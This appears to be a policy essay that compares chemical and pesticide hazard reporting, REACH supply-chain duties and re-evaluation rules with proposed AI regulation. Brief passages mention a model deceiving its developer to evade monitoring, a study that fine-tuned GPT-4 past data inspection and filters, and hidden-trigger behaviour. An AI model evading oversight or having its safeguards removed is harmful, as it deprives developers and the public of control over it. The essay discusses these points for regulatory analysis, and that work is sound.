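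Pesticide regulators have the opposite problem of too many minor reports. In fiscal years 2013 to 2015, the EPA received an average of 237 studies and 107,798 incidents a year. About 94 percent of the incidents were reported only as totals, without individual details. The agency budgeted roughly 13 minutes of staff time per incident. The incident count would have been much higher if the EPA had not dropped most reports from people who were exposed but had no symptoms. Such reports made up nearly half the calls that one poison control centre handled for a large pesticide company.

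A large number of reports can also be hard to interpret. Over about a decade, the EPA received more than 100,000 incident reports about Seresto flea and tick collars, including more than 2,500 that involved pet deaths, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025). Some of those pets would have died anyway, and the rate of harm depends on how many collars people bought. The Inspector General's office found that the reporting system collected too little data to judge whether pet products were causing unreasonable harm, and that the EPA had no measurable standard for deciding. The EPA had begun asking manufacturers for sales figures after reports about a different type of pet treatment rose in 2009. An AI regulator would similarly need to know how many people had used a model, and for what, before it could compare incident rates.

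### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont had used PFOA since 1951 at Washington Works, a plant in West Virginia that made products related to Teflon. In 1981 the company studied pregnant workers and their babies and found the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta, but it did not report this to the EPA.

The account comes from *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama, 2005), a memo by the EPA's head of enforcement. In 1987 DuPont learned that tap water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline of one part per billion. It confirmed this in 1988 and 1991 but did not report it either. In May 1997 the EPA asked the company for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under a waste permit. DuPont replied the following month but left out the 1981 data.

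The EPA found out in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents while suing the company on behalf of local residents. The agency filed its first complaint in July 2004. In September Bilott sent the agency blood test results from twelve people living near the plant, whose PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with a national average of about 5. During settlement talks DuPont handed over 41 boxes of documents, in which the EPA found three unreported 1997 rat studies.

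DuPont argued that the 1981 results only confirmed what it had already submitted from animal studies. The EPA disagreed because it had no human data on the subject and gave human data more weight. Under the agency's reading of "reasonably supports", a company cannot withhold a finding just because it is inconclusive. It can still argue, as DuPont did, that the finding only confirms earlier submissions, because information the EPA already has is exempt.

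#### How $184 million became $10 million

The law allowed a penalty of $25,000, later $27,500, for each day of violation. For the 7,204 days between June 1981 and March 2001, the maximum for the placenta data alone was $183.8 million. The EPA did not expect a judge to award the full amount. If the judge decided that the missing data had not directly disrupted the agency's work, the EPA's penalty policy would divide the sum by 30, to about $6.1 million. If the judge counted only the five years before the complaint, the maximum would be about $16.6 million. DuPont could also have argued that the EPA was too late to bring the claim at all.

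EPA and DuPont announced a settlement on 14 December 2005. DuPont agreed to pay a penalty of $10.25 million for eight alleged violations and to spend $6.25 million on projects, mostly research into whether its products break down into PFOA. ENR reported that DuPont settled "without any admission of liability". EPA (2005) said it had never obtained a larger civil administrative penalty under any federal environmental law. Its appeals board decided the case a week later, according to the entry for EPA's *E.I. Du Pont de Numours and Company* (2005).

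The penalty comes to about $1,400 for each day of the nearly twenty years that the placenta data stayed secret. A large company could accept that price to keep a profitable product free of restrictions. Still, Nakayama noted that other companies began sending the EPA significantly more information after the agency filed the complaint, so the prospect of a large case had some effect.

### The audit programme of the 1990s

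By 1991 the EPA suspected that many companies had old studies in their files that they should have reported. Some companies complained that the very high penalties discouraged them from searching their files, because an audit could reveal years of violations, with a fine for every day.

The EPA offered companies a one-time deal. A company that registered by 2 May 1991 would review its files and submit the overdue studies. It would pay a fixed penalty of $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. In return, the EPA would give up further civil penalties for the late reporting of those studies. It warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not join.

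A company that reported an animal study ten years late paid $6,000 under the programme. The penalty could have been about $3 million at the old daily rate, under the formula that the EPA later applied to DuPont's less serious violations. The cap also encouraged companies to be thorough, because a company with only animal studies reached it at the 167th and paid nothing for any more.

The programme's 123 participating companies submitted about 10,500 notices, an average of 85 each. That is more than half of the 19,250 notices that the EPA received between 1977 and November 2013. This large backlog suggests that the duty had worked badly in its first fourteen years, since companies already had the studies but had not reported them on time.

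The EPA had planned to finish the programme within months, but it did not announce settlements until October 1996, after several changes to the terms. When the agency later pursued DuPont over the contaminated tap water, the company claimed that the programme's documents had waived enforcement. The judge admitted "great difficulty making sense" of them, and the EPA limited the penalties it sought on that count to the years 1992 to 1996. DuPont had taken part in the programme, but the EPA learned of the 1981 placenta data only when Bilott sent it. Reduced penalties can persuade companies to search their files, but a regulator still needs a way to check what they leave out.

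### What AI developers must report

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to report serious incidents involving their most advanced models to the AI Office. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
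- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

A provider has to report a death or a disruption of infrastructure if it reasonably suspects that its model was responsible. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, the evidence of the model's involvement and what the provider is doing about it. The provider then sends updates every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report that analyses the causes. Samwald and colleagues point out that information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident, so providers have to keep records beforehand. The Code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will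 hold in practice.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, will allow 72 hours. SB 53 defines four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
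- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The first definition is narrow. Under it, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's parameters if nobody has yet been hurt, whereas the EU's Code requires a report within five days.

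#### A laboratory finding without an incident

Suppose a developer's researchers discover that a hosted model can plan and carry out an attack on a simulated power grid. The model has been on sale for a year, and no customer has tried this. Under a rule like section 8(e), the developer would have to report the finding within 30 days, because it reasonably supports the conclusion that the model presents a substantial risk.

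In California, a finding that customers could use a released model to cause harm is not a critical safety incident. Three of the four definitions require actual harm. The fourth does not, but it covers only deception of the developer and excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. These cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, so they may never include a finding about what customers could do with the same model.

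The EU's incident deadlines do not apply either, because nothing harmful has happened. The finding could still require the provider to update its model report to the AI Office. The provider may also have to reassess its whole safety framework if capabilities have changed materially or if near misses suggest the risks are unacceptable. If it then revises the framework, it must send the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the revision.

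These updates are the closest AI equivalent of section 8(e), but the provider decides whether a finding is material and has no fixed deadline for analysing it. The EPA expects companies to submit the raw finding first and the analysis later.

| Duty | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does a test result alone count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA section 8(e) | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk | 30 days | Yes |
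| FIFRA section 6(a)(2) | New facts about a pesticide's adverse effects | 15 days for an alleged human death, longer for most other incidents | Yes |
| EU pesticide regulation, Article 56 | New information suggesting that a product no longer meets the conditions for approval | Immediately | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice, incident reports | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days | No, but it may require an updated model report |
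| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Generally no |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Generally no |

The discoveries of summer 2026 show large gaps in these incident duties. Anthropic's attack on the HAWK signature scheme is not an incident under any of these definitions, because nobody was using the scheme yet. A customer's demonstration that GPT-5.6 Sol can build a complete attack on WordPress would count only if somebody then used the attack to cause serious harm.

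It is hard to know how well the incident duties work, because the reports are mostly confidential. The AI Act protects the confidentiality of what providers send to the AI Office, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. California's emergency office is due to produce anonymised annual summaries from January 2027. The AI Office has been able to fine providers only since August 2026.

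### The incentive not to test

A duty to report known hazards can make companies less willing to look for them. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that US law already rewarded chemical companies for not studying their products, because injured people usually had to prove that a chemical caused their illness and could not do so without research.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012) model the problem economically in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Mandatory disclosure lets consumers benefit from whatever companies know, but companies investigate more when disclosure is voluntary because they can keep quiet about bad results. Either rule can therefore be better for society, depending on which effect is larger. The two rules have the same effect if companies are strictly liable, meaning that they pay for any harm their products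 cause even if they took proper care. They then gain nothing by hiding risks from their customers.

A duty to report hazards can discourage developers from testing for them. For example, a developer might consider a test that costs $2 million and would bring $9 million in benefits, such as a better product. The test has a 20 percent chance of revealing a dangerous capability, and reporting it would cost the developer $50 million in restrictions and lost sales. Without a duty to report, the developer can keep a bad result to itself, so the test is worth $7 million. With the duty, the expected cost of reporting is 20 percent of $50 million, or $10 million, so the test loses $3 million on average and the developer does not run it.

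The developer could also run the test and hide the result. If it has a 10 percent chance of being caught, and would then pay the $50 million plus a fine, the fine must exceed $450 million for reporting to cost less than hiding. DuPont's $10.25 million fine and New York's $1 million maximum for a first violation are both far below that. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover could reach that amount only for a company with turnover of at least about €15 billion.

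#### Ways to make testing worthwhile

The most direct way to stop developers from avoiding a test is to require it. The EU's Code already requires evaluations before release and at intervals afterwards. But a regulator can only require tests that somebody has thought of, and a developer can run them half-heartedly. Mythos Preview's first attempts on AES produced nothing, and a developer that stopped there could have truthfully reported finding no such capability. The pesticide rule on abandoned studies suggests a partial answer. Regulators could require developers to disclose tests they ended early, along with the time, tools and computing they used.

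A regulator can also lower the cost of reporting. If a developer that reports promptly loses only $20 million, perhaps because it can fix the problem without withdrawing the model, the expected cost falls to $4 million and the test is worth $3 million again. The EPA's audit programme did something similar by reducing fines for overdue reports of studies that companies had already completed. Reduced fines may not lead to new tests, because a developer that has never run a test has no overdue report to be fined for. Most of the $50 million would also probably come from restrictions and customers' reactions, which a regulator cannot simply waive if the danger is real.

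A developer has more reason to test if outsiders might find the capability anyway. Suppose that researchers or customers have a 60 percent chance of finding it if the developer does not look. Ignorance then costs the developer an expected $6 million (20 percent × 60 percent × $50 million). Testing adds only $4 million to its expected losses instead of $10 million, so the test is worth running. The legal protection that Abraham and Bucknall propose for outside researchers would therefore encourage developers to test, as well as helping those researchers produce findings themselves.

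Whistleblowers make it riskier for a developer to hide a result. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports that the developer would not have to make, such as one about the power-grid finding. But it does not cover all staff, and people outside the safety teams may be the first to notice a new capability.

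These measures would probably work best together, because compulsory tests cover the dangers regulators already expect, while outsiders and staff are more likely to reveal unexpected ones. None of them fully removes a developer's incentive to avoid looking for a capability that only it could find.

### Confidential reports of dangerous capabilities

Several researchers have proposed that AI developers report capabilities before they cause harm. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2024) recommends that developers share safety-critical information with governments, other developers and independent experts. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee, Kraprayoon et al., 2024) proposes that a government coordinator receive reports from whoever discovers a capability and pass them to the agencies and companies that can prepare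 defences. Security researchers similarly warn a software maker privately about a flaw before they publish it.

The case for confidentiality is stronger for AI than for chemicals. A notice describing how a tester got a model to attack a power grid could serve as instructions, whereas a notice that a solvent causes liver tumours is of little use to someone who wants to hurt people. Even knowing that a capability exists may help attackers, because it gives them a reason to keep trying after their first attempts fail. An archive of such reports would also attract thieves.

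Keeping hazard reports secret can also hide a regulator's inaction. If section 8(e) notices had been confidential, outsiders could not have seen how little the EPA was doing with them. Journalists were able to read the GenX notices in the ChemView database and noticed that the agency had overlooked them. In 2019 The Intercept used the same database to identify 40 other PFAS compounds whose manufacturers had reported serious health effects in animals.

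Chemical companies deal with this conflict by filing two versions, a complete one for the EPA and a public one without trade secrets. A developer could likewise publish the model's name, the general type of capability and the steps it had taken, and send the prompts, tools and outputs only to the regulator. This would need firm rules about what can be left out of the public version. For decades, chemical companies routinely deleted the chemical's name, and the EPA began to challenge this systematically only in 2010. A public notice that didn't name the AI model would be just as useless to firms that had built products on it.

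## Duties of those who adapt or reuse the product

A notice about a dangerous capability is useful only if the firms that built on the model can act on it. Few of these firms will have trained the model themselves. One company may fine-tune another's model and sell the result to a third, which builds an application on it.

Chemicals pass through similar supply chains. The manufacturer usually knows the most about a substance's hazards, but its customers decide how much of it their workers breathe. Under REACH, both have duties and must exchange information.

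### How REACH divides the work

A company that makes or imports at least ten tonnes a year of a hazardous substance must work out how people can use it safely. The company describes the conditions for safe use in exposure scenarios, which it attaches to the safety data sheet it sends to customers. According to the European Chemicals Agency's guide *How downstream users can handle exposure scenarios* (2016), these conditions cover how a company runs its process and what precautions it takes. A scenario might limit a factory to 50 kilograms a day or require closed equipment.

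A business customer, which REACH calls a downstream user, compares the scenario with its own use of the substance. If it resells the substance in a mixture, it also considers how its customers are likely to use the mixture. If everything matches, it only has to keep a record. It can sometimes make up for a small difference. For example, if a scenario assumes that a lubricant contains 10 percent of a substance and the customer's product contains 25 percent, shorter working times might keep exposure low enough. The calculation used to check this is called scaling, and the supplier has to provide the method for it.

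If the scenario does not cover the use, the customer has five options:

- ask the supplier to assess the use and add a scenario for it
- change its own process to meet the existing conditions
- replace the substance or the activity with a safer one
- find a supplier whose scenario does cover the use
- carry out its own safety assessment

Under Articles 37 to 39 of REACH, reproduced in *Title V Downstream Users* (2011), a supplier that receives a request to cover a use must respond within one month or before its next delivery, whichever is later. If health or environmental reasons prevent it from supporting the use, it must explain them in writing to ECHA and the customer. It may keep selling the substance if it includes these reasons with the safety information. The customer may then proceed with the use if its own assessment supports it.

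A customer that chooses to do its own assessment has twelve months from receiving the data sheet for a registered substance to complete it, and six months to notify ECHA. The notification identifies the customer, the supplier and the substance, and briefly describes the use. *Downstream Users*, guidance from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, explains that the customer does not have to send ECHA the assessment itself. Under REACH Online's *Annex XII*, the customer can also accept the supplier's hazard findings and assess only the exposure from its own use.

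A company that uses less than one tonne of the substance a year does not have to write an assessment. It must still notify ECHA, consider the risks and take suitable precautions. There are also exemptions for research and for mixtures that contain very little of the substance.

Article 34 requires customers to report new information about hazards to their suppliers, and to tell them if a recommended precaution seems inappropriate. When a supplier learns something new about the hazards or how to control them, it must update the data sheet without delay. One user's discovery can therefore reach other users through their shared supplier.

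### One solvent, three companies

One of ECHA's examples concerns a volatile solvent. The manufacturer sells it to a formulator, which mixes it into a product for companies that process plastics. The exposure scenario requires closed equipment, because workers could otherwise inhale the vapour. The formulator uses closed equipment but does not know whether all its customers do. It has to tell them, in the data sheet for its mixture, that the scenario covers only closed systems, but it does not have to inspect them.

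Suppose one of these customers uses five tonnes of the solvent a year in open tanks and receives the data sheet on 1 March 2027. On 10 March it asks the formulator to cover use in open tanks. The formulator has until 10 April to respond if the next delivery is due on 20 March, or until 1 June if the next delivery is due that day. It can assess the use itself or pass the question to the manufacturer.

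If the answer is that open tanks would expose workers to too much vapour, the plastics company could enclose its tanks, buy a different product, or try to show in its own assessment that strong extraction fans would protect its workers. For that assessment, it could rely on the manufacturer's toxicity data and estimate only how much vapour the workers would breathe. It would have to notify ECHA by 1 September 2027 and finish the assessment by 1 March 2028.

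The company can proceed without waiting for ECHA to approve the assessment, whereas in the United States it would have to wait for a decision after filing a significant new use notice. REACH relies on the company's honesty and on inspectors who may visit later.

### What US suppliers owe

In the United States, a company that sells a chemical under a significant new use rule (SNUR) must by default file a notice, even if it plans no new use itself (40 CFR 721.5). It can avoid this only if it can document one of three things about each customer: that it told the customer about the rule in writing, that the customer already knew about the rule, or that the customer cannot carry out the new use.

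The guide on the Government of Canada website gives the example of a rule that lists spraying a chemical as a new use. If a seller discovers that a customer is spraying it without having filed a notice, the seller must stop supplying that customer and file a notice itself. It can avoid both steps by writing to the customer and the EPA's enforcement staff within 15 working days. It must then get a written assurance from the customer within another 15 working days and send the EPA a copy. If the seller later learns that the customer has broken this assurance, it must stop deliveries at once. It can resume them after someone has filed a notice and the review has ended, or when the EPA gives permission.

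The duty to stop supply depends on what the seller knows. Sellers do not have to monitor their customers, so a seller that does not ask how customers use the chemical is less likely to lose a sale. Many SNURs partly make up for this by requiring sellers to record the name and address of each direct customer and the date and quantity of every sale, so the EPA can trace a chemical from one company to the next.

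### How well the information travels

In 2017 inspectors in 29 European countries visited 898 companies to check how safety information moved along the supply chain. ECHA's *REF-5 Project Report* (2018) found that 18 percent of the companies had broken at least one of the rules. The companies were not a representative sample.

Of the 519 companies inspected as users, 24 percent had not received an exposure scenario, and almost none of these had asked their supplier why. Among companies in the middle of the supply chain, 43 percent had come across a use that their supplier's information did not cover, and 70 percent of those had not told the supplier.

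The same group was much better at reporting unsuitable precautions. Only 2 percent of the companies that thought a recommended precaution was inappropriate or unnecessary had failed to tell their supplier. One likely reason is that REACH requires companies to report unsuitable precautions but only allows them to ask a supplier to cover a use. Companies may also not want to reveal how they use a substance or risk being advised against that use.

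About 36 of the user companies were operating outside the conditions they had received, and only one had written its own assessment because of this. Some of the others may have qualified for an exemption. The inspectors rarely imposed penalties. Of the 665 enforcement measures they took across the project, 477 were spoken or written advice and 28 were fines.

Even when the documents arrived, they often had serious faults. ECHA staff looked at 50 of the safety assessments behind the scenarios and repeatedly found problems such as incorrect exposure estimates. Inspectors complained of wording too vague for users to understand. Users could not verify some conditions, such as the percentage effectiveness of a ventilation system. Most suppliers sent every customer the same set of scenarios, and about a third of the sets contained more than ten.

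Data sheets seem to have improved since then. In a project reported in 2013, 52 percent of 4,500 data sheets broke the rules, according to Suleiman's *Learning from enforcement on the supply chain and extended Safety Data Sheet* (2019). In a later project, described in Textination's *ECHA* (2024), 35 percent of more than 2,500 did. The two projects did not check the same requirements, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

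### Conditions of safe use for a model

The provider of an AI model could write its own version of an exposure scenario. The EU AI Act already requires it to give some documentation to firms that build on the model. Conditions of safe use would add limits to that documentation, based on what the provider had tested, and a customer that wanted to exceed them would have to take some further step.

| Subject | Possible condition | Who could check it |
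|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No training on material about biological weapons, and a test of refusals after every training run | The provider of a hosted model, or the modifier of an open-weight one |
| Tools and effort | Web search and a code editor, with no more than four hours of work on each task | Whoever runs the model, from its logs |
| Safeguards | The filter for hacking requests stays on | Whoever runs the filter, or an inspector with access to it |
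| Access | Identity checks for anyone who uses the security features | The company that offers the application |
| Uses advised against | Control of equipment in a power grid | The company that builds or buys the application |

The experience with ventilation suggests that customers should be able to measure whether they meet the conditions. A condition that the fine-tuned model must refuse at least 98 of 100 dangerous requests would be much clearer than "maintain adequate safeguards", which would be of little use. The provider or an outside laboratory would need to keep some of the requests secret.

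Suppose one company, the modifier, fine-tunes a model to be a security assistant, and an application company connects the assistant to its clients' live networks. The provider's conditions cover reviewing code but not attacking systems. If the modifier trains the model on examples of attacks, it goes beyond those conditions. It could ask the provider to test the new version, switch to a model whose conditions cover the work, or do the tests itself. It would then write conditions for the application company, which would have to check whether those conditions covered live networks. If the application company discovered an unexpected ability, it would tell the modifier, which would tell the provider. The provider could then warn its other customers.

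The modifier in this example could not use the shortcut in Annex XII. A plastics company can rely on the manufacturer's toxicity data because an open tank does not change the solvent. Similarly, an application company that only lets more people use a model could rely on the provider's capability tests. Fine-tuning can change the hazard, so the modifier would have to test the model again, at least in the areas its training might affect. New tools can also make a model more capable, so an application company that added them might have to do some testing too.

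REACH's one-tonne exemption is also hard to apply to AI, because a very small amount of fine-tuning can break a model's safeguards. An exemption for applications with few users would make more sense, provided the users could not copy the model.

### Modifiers, original developers or the courts

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) compare three ways of dealing with people who modify other developers' models, whether by fine-tuning them or by changing them in another way, such as adding scaffolding. They discuss the EU and the UK in particular, and point out that governments could combine the approaches.

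A government could regulate modifiers directly, for example by requiring them to register, update the model's documentation, test the new version, replace any safeguards they had weakened or report incidents. A regulator could then act against someone who had made a dangerous version, even if the original developer had done nothing wrong. Well-meaning modifiers would also know their legal duties. But the regulator would have to deal with far more firms, many of them small.

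Another approach is to make original developers responsible for reducing the risk from modifications. A developer might have to test how dangerous fine-tuning could make its model, check who its customers are, monitor or limit their fine-tuning, and leave a safety margin for improvements it had not tried. Many developers already do some of this. But if a modifier did something dangerous anyway, the regulator might have no power over that modifier. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to fine-tune a model on data that the parent was not allowed to use, unless the law held the parent responsible. Developers might also protect themselves by banning harmless modifications or storing more of their customers' conversations.

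The lightest approach relies on guidance and liability. Under tort law, a court can order a careless modifier to pay for harm that no regulator foresaw, and firms that cause no harm pay nothing. However, an injured person would have to show that the modifier was careless and that this caused the injury, usually with little information about the model. Guidance is quicker to introduce than legislation, and courts might use it to judge what counts as reasonable care, but firms could still ignore it.

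#### The recommendation

Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance for both sides. Modifiers would choose models that come with documentation and a way to report incidents. Original developers would warn modifiers when a change seemed to have made a model more dangerous. This exchange is much like the one REACH requires. Williams and colleagues think that once a government regulates original developers, it should also require those developers to deal with the risk from modifications. They expect some modifiers will eventually need duties of their own, but want governments to look for evidence of harm from modified models before imposing those duties.

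They also sketch a test for who should have these duties. A modifier would be covered only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either had knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way or had another reason to believe that the risk might now be unacceptable. Such a reason could be a warning from the original developer, a big improvement on tasks in a high-risk field, or the use of a large amount of computation. A modifier that met the test would have to register and show either that its version was still acceptably safe or that it had taken effective precautions, such as restricting who could use it.

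This test would catch dangerous small modifications better than the European Commission's one-third threshold, because removing safeguards would count no matter how little computation it took. The computation criterion would matter less, and Williams and colleagues suggest setting it very high at first, perhaps at 10 percent of the amount that brings an original model under regulation. If that amount were 10²⁵ operations, a modifier would reach the criterion at 10²⁴.

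The weak point is the word "knowingly". Williams and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A modifier that never tested its version would not know this had happened, and so might have no duties. This creates an incentive to avoid testing, as happens with hazard reports. A short compulsory test after fine-tuning would largely remove that incentive.

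Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused harm, which is a reason not to rush into broad regulation. But they also note that harm is hard to trace to a modification, and that news reports rarely establish whether a model had been modified. A government that waits for evidence of harm therefore needs a way to find out which model was involved.

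### Buyer checks, directions for use and traceability

Williams and colleagues discuss three methods from chemical and food law for tracking a product after it leaves its maker.

EU law on explosives precursors covers chemicals, such as ammonium nitrate, that people can use to make bombs. A seller must check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose, obtain documents such as a licence, and report suspicious transactions and unusually large purchases. An AI provider could make similar checks before letting a customer fine-tune a model for hacking or virology. These checks would work best for abilities that few customers need. A security company can usually show what business it is in, and a language school that wants a model to correct French essays would not need checking.

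In the United States, the maker of a food additive must label it with adequate directions for use, so that food producers can stay within the legal limits. The equivalent for an AI model would be conditions of safe use like those in the table above.

EU food law requires every business to know who it got a product from and who it supplied the product to, a principle known as "one step back – one step forward". If inspectors find a contaminated ingredient, they can trace it back to its source and forward to the foods that contain it, without any single company having to map the whole chain.

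The same principle could apply to AI models. If researchers discovered a dangerous capability in a base model, the provider would tell the regulator which companies had fine-tuned it, and each of those companies would list the applications built on its version. After an incident, the regulator could trace the application involved back to the base model.

The records would need a reliable way to identify each version. The content hashes that some hosts compute from a model's files would do this, but a fine-tuned model's hash does not identify its parent model. The modifier would have to record both models' hashes, and a dishonest modifier could leave out the parent's.

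### Objections to regulating modifiers

By early 2025 the sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models. Williams and colleagues thought that many of these were modified versions of other models, and estimated that there were thousands of modifiers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. The totals in late 2026 are probably much higher.

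A regulator would not have to review every version, and none could. REACH applies to many business users, but those that stay within their supplier's conditions file nothing. The test that Williams and colleagues propose would also exclude every version of an unregulated model. The Hugging Face total does not show how many versions would remain, because it counts versions of highly capable models together with the rest.

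The work of complying is a more serious problem. A small firm has fewer people to do the paperwork, and it may give up or ignore the rules, expecting nobody to notice. ChemRadar's *ECHA Holds Webinar on SDS Inspection Findings* reports that small chemical companies have trouble preparing data sheets that comply. Williams and colleagues say there may be too few experts to produce good safety arguments for many firms.

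Exempting small firms would be unsafe, because even a few people can remove a model's safeguards. Giving them cheap ways to comply would be better. A small firm could stay within the provider's conditions or ask the provider to test its version. Trade associations could also help. In the chemical industry, they collect standard descriptions of how their members use substances, so each company does not have to write its own.

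A modifier may also be unable to judge the risk. If it fine-tunes a model through a provider's interface, it may know little about how the provider trained the model or which safeguards the model has. Manufacturers that use chemicals report a similar problem. In a presentation to ECHA's enforcement forum, industry representatives said that inspectors often tell manufacturers to get correct data sheets from their suppliers, but that manufacturers cannot force suppliers to provide them.

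The law could deal with this by giving modifiers a right to the information, which the regulator would enforce against the provider. Modifiers would then be responsible only for tests they could run from the outside, and the provider would run those that needed deeper access. This arrangement works only if the provider is still involved, and with open-weight models it often isn't.

### Fine-tuning on the provider's computers

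When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the provider usually receives the training data, carries out the training and runs the finished version. It can inspect the data, test the new version before the customer uses it, watch for misuse afterwards and shut the version down. A chemical company can cancel its next delivery but cannot easily retrieve the drums it has already sold. The US rule on customers' new uses would therefore be more effective for hosted models than it is for chemicals.

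However, deadlines for AI would have to be much shorter. A chemical supplier has 15 working days just to write to its customer, but GPT-5.6 Sol needed slightly more than ten hours to turn a WordPress flaw into a complete attack. An AI provider could suspend a suspicious version before asking for an explanation.

Inspecting the training data is not enough to catch harmful fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used OpenAI's interface to fine-tune GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, evading both the data inspection and the filters on the model's inputs and outputs. A provider would also have to test the fine-tuned model, and even then might miss behaviour that appears only in response to a hidden signal.

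The law would also have to define what counts as a provider's knowledge of its customers. Its logs may contain clear evidence of misuse that no employee has read. If the law counted only what employees had noticed, the provider would be better off not looking, just as a chemical seller would be better off not asking its customers questions. A better model would be the EPA's standard for hazard reports, which holds a company responsible for what a prudent person in its position would know.

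Such a standard would encourage providers to monitor their customers more closely. Williams and colleagues warn that this could harm privacy, and some customers handle medical or legal secrets. A regulator could limit this harm by requiring close monitoring only for fine-tuning in high-risk fields.

Cutting off a customer also does little good if the customer can switch to another provider. To prevent this, providers would need a shared register of customers who had broken the rules. Customers would need a way to correct mistakes in the register, since a wrongly listed firm could lose access to every major model at once.

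### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model may not know who has downloaded it and cannot see what they do with it. Once users have the model, the developer has no further deliveries to stop and practically no way to recall the copies. The developer could use the licence that users accept before downloading to tell them about a new-use rule, much as a chemical seller does by letter. This would inform honest users but not stop anyone who intended to cause harm.

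The developer therefore has to consider modifications before release. In the solvent example, the manufacturer can refuse to support open tanks. The developer of an open-weight model has to assume that some users will remove every safeguard, and to ask whether the model would still be acceptably safe. OpenAI tried to answer this for gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as possible. Williams and colleagues propose duties for modifiers, but would exempt them if the original developer had shown that its model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

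Honest modifiers of open-weight models could still have useful duties. In some ways they are better placed to carry them out than customers who fine-tune a hosted model, because they have the parameters and can run any test they like. They could record which model they started from and what they changed. If they discovered a new hazard, they could report it to the original developer, as Article 34 of REACH requires of chemical users. The developer could then publish a warning, though some people with copies might not see it.

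Sites that host open-weight models are in a similar position to chemical distributors. Under REACH, a distributor passes exposure scenarios down the supply chain and information about customers' uses back up. A hosting site could require anyone who uploads a modified model to name the original, include its conditions of safe use and state whether they changed the safeguards. It could also forward reports of new hazards to the original developer. Williams and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage these sites to adopt guidance, but leave open whether the law should regulate the sites.

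A hosting site would be easier to supervise than thousands of modifiers, and it could remove a version that broke its rules. But people could share the files elsewhere, and someone who modified a model for private use would not need to upload it.

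## Re-evaluation by schedule and by trigger

A duty to report hazards has no effect until somebody finds one, and the firms best placed to look often have reasons not to. Chemical law therefore sometimes requires a product to be re-evaluated even when nobody has reported a hazard. A regulator can make later tests a condition of market entry, schedule reviews, or reopen an evaluation when new evidence appears.

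Much depends on whether the product can still be sold if the review is late. A company that can keep selling has little reason to hurry, and an understaffed agency nearly always has more urgent work.

### Tests that fall due after sales begin

When the EPA lets a new chemical onto the market under an order, it can postpone expensive tests until sales justify them. The order sets a limit on total production, or sometimes a date, and the company may not go past it until it submits the results. Suppose the limit is 50,000 kilograms and the test is a 90-day inhalation study in rats. A company that makes 10,000 kilograms a year has five years to submit the study. If the product fails in its second year, the company doesn't have to pay for the test.

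Tying the test to production volume suits chemicals because exposure tends to grow with output, so the demand for evidence grows with exposure. The limit is also largely self-enforcing, because a company that skips the test must stop at 50,000 kilograms or break the order, and its production records will show which it did. The difficulty is choosing the limit, since a company could sell 49,000 kilograms of something very toxic without doing the test.

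Conditional registration under FIFRA is looser. The EPA can let a company sell a pesticide before all the required data exist, provided the company supplies the rest later. Because the product is on sale in the meantime, the company loses nothing by being slow unless the agency moves to cancel the registration.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2013 that the EPA had no reliable system for tracking whether companies had sent in the missing data on time. The EPA could not say how many conditional registrations there were, partly because its database did not let staff change a product's status once the company had met the conditions. Drug companies had a poor record on the studies they promised the FDA, but the number of those studies was known.

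An AI regulator could copy the production limit by capping the number of users. For example, a developer might be limited to 100,000 accounts for a new model until it had finished a longer set of hacking tests. Providers already count their accounts, and the prospect of a larger market would give them a good reason to finish the tests. But the number of users is a poorer guide to danger than kilograms of solvent, because one skilled customer was enough to find the WordPress flaw. A cap would help most with harms that build up across many users, and it could not work for an open-weight model, which anyone can copy.

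### Reviews on a calendar

In 2007 Congress required the EPA to review every pesticide on a 15-year cycle, as National Law Review describes. The agency must decide whether each product still meets the standard for registration, given changes in science, policy and how people use it. The first deadline, for 726 groups of pesticides registered before October 2007, was 1 October 2022.

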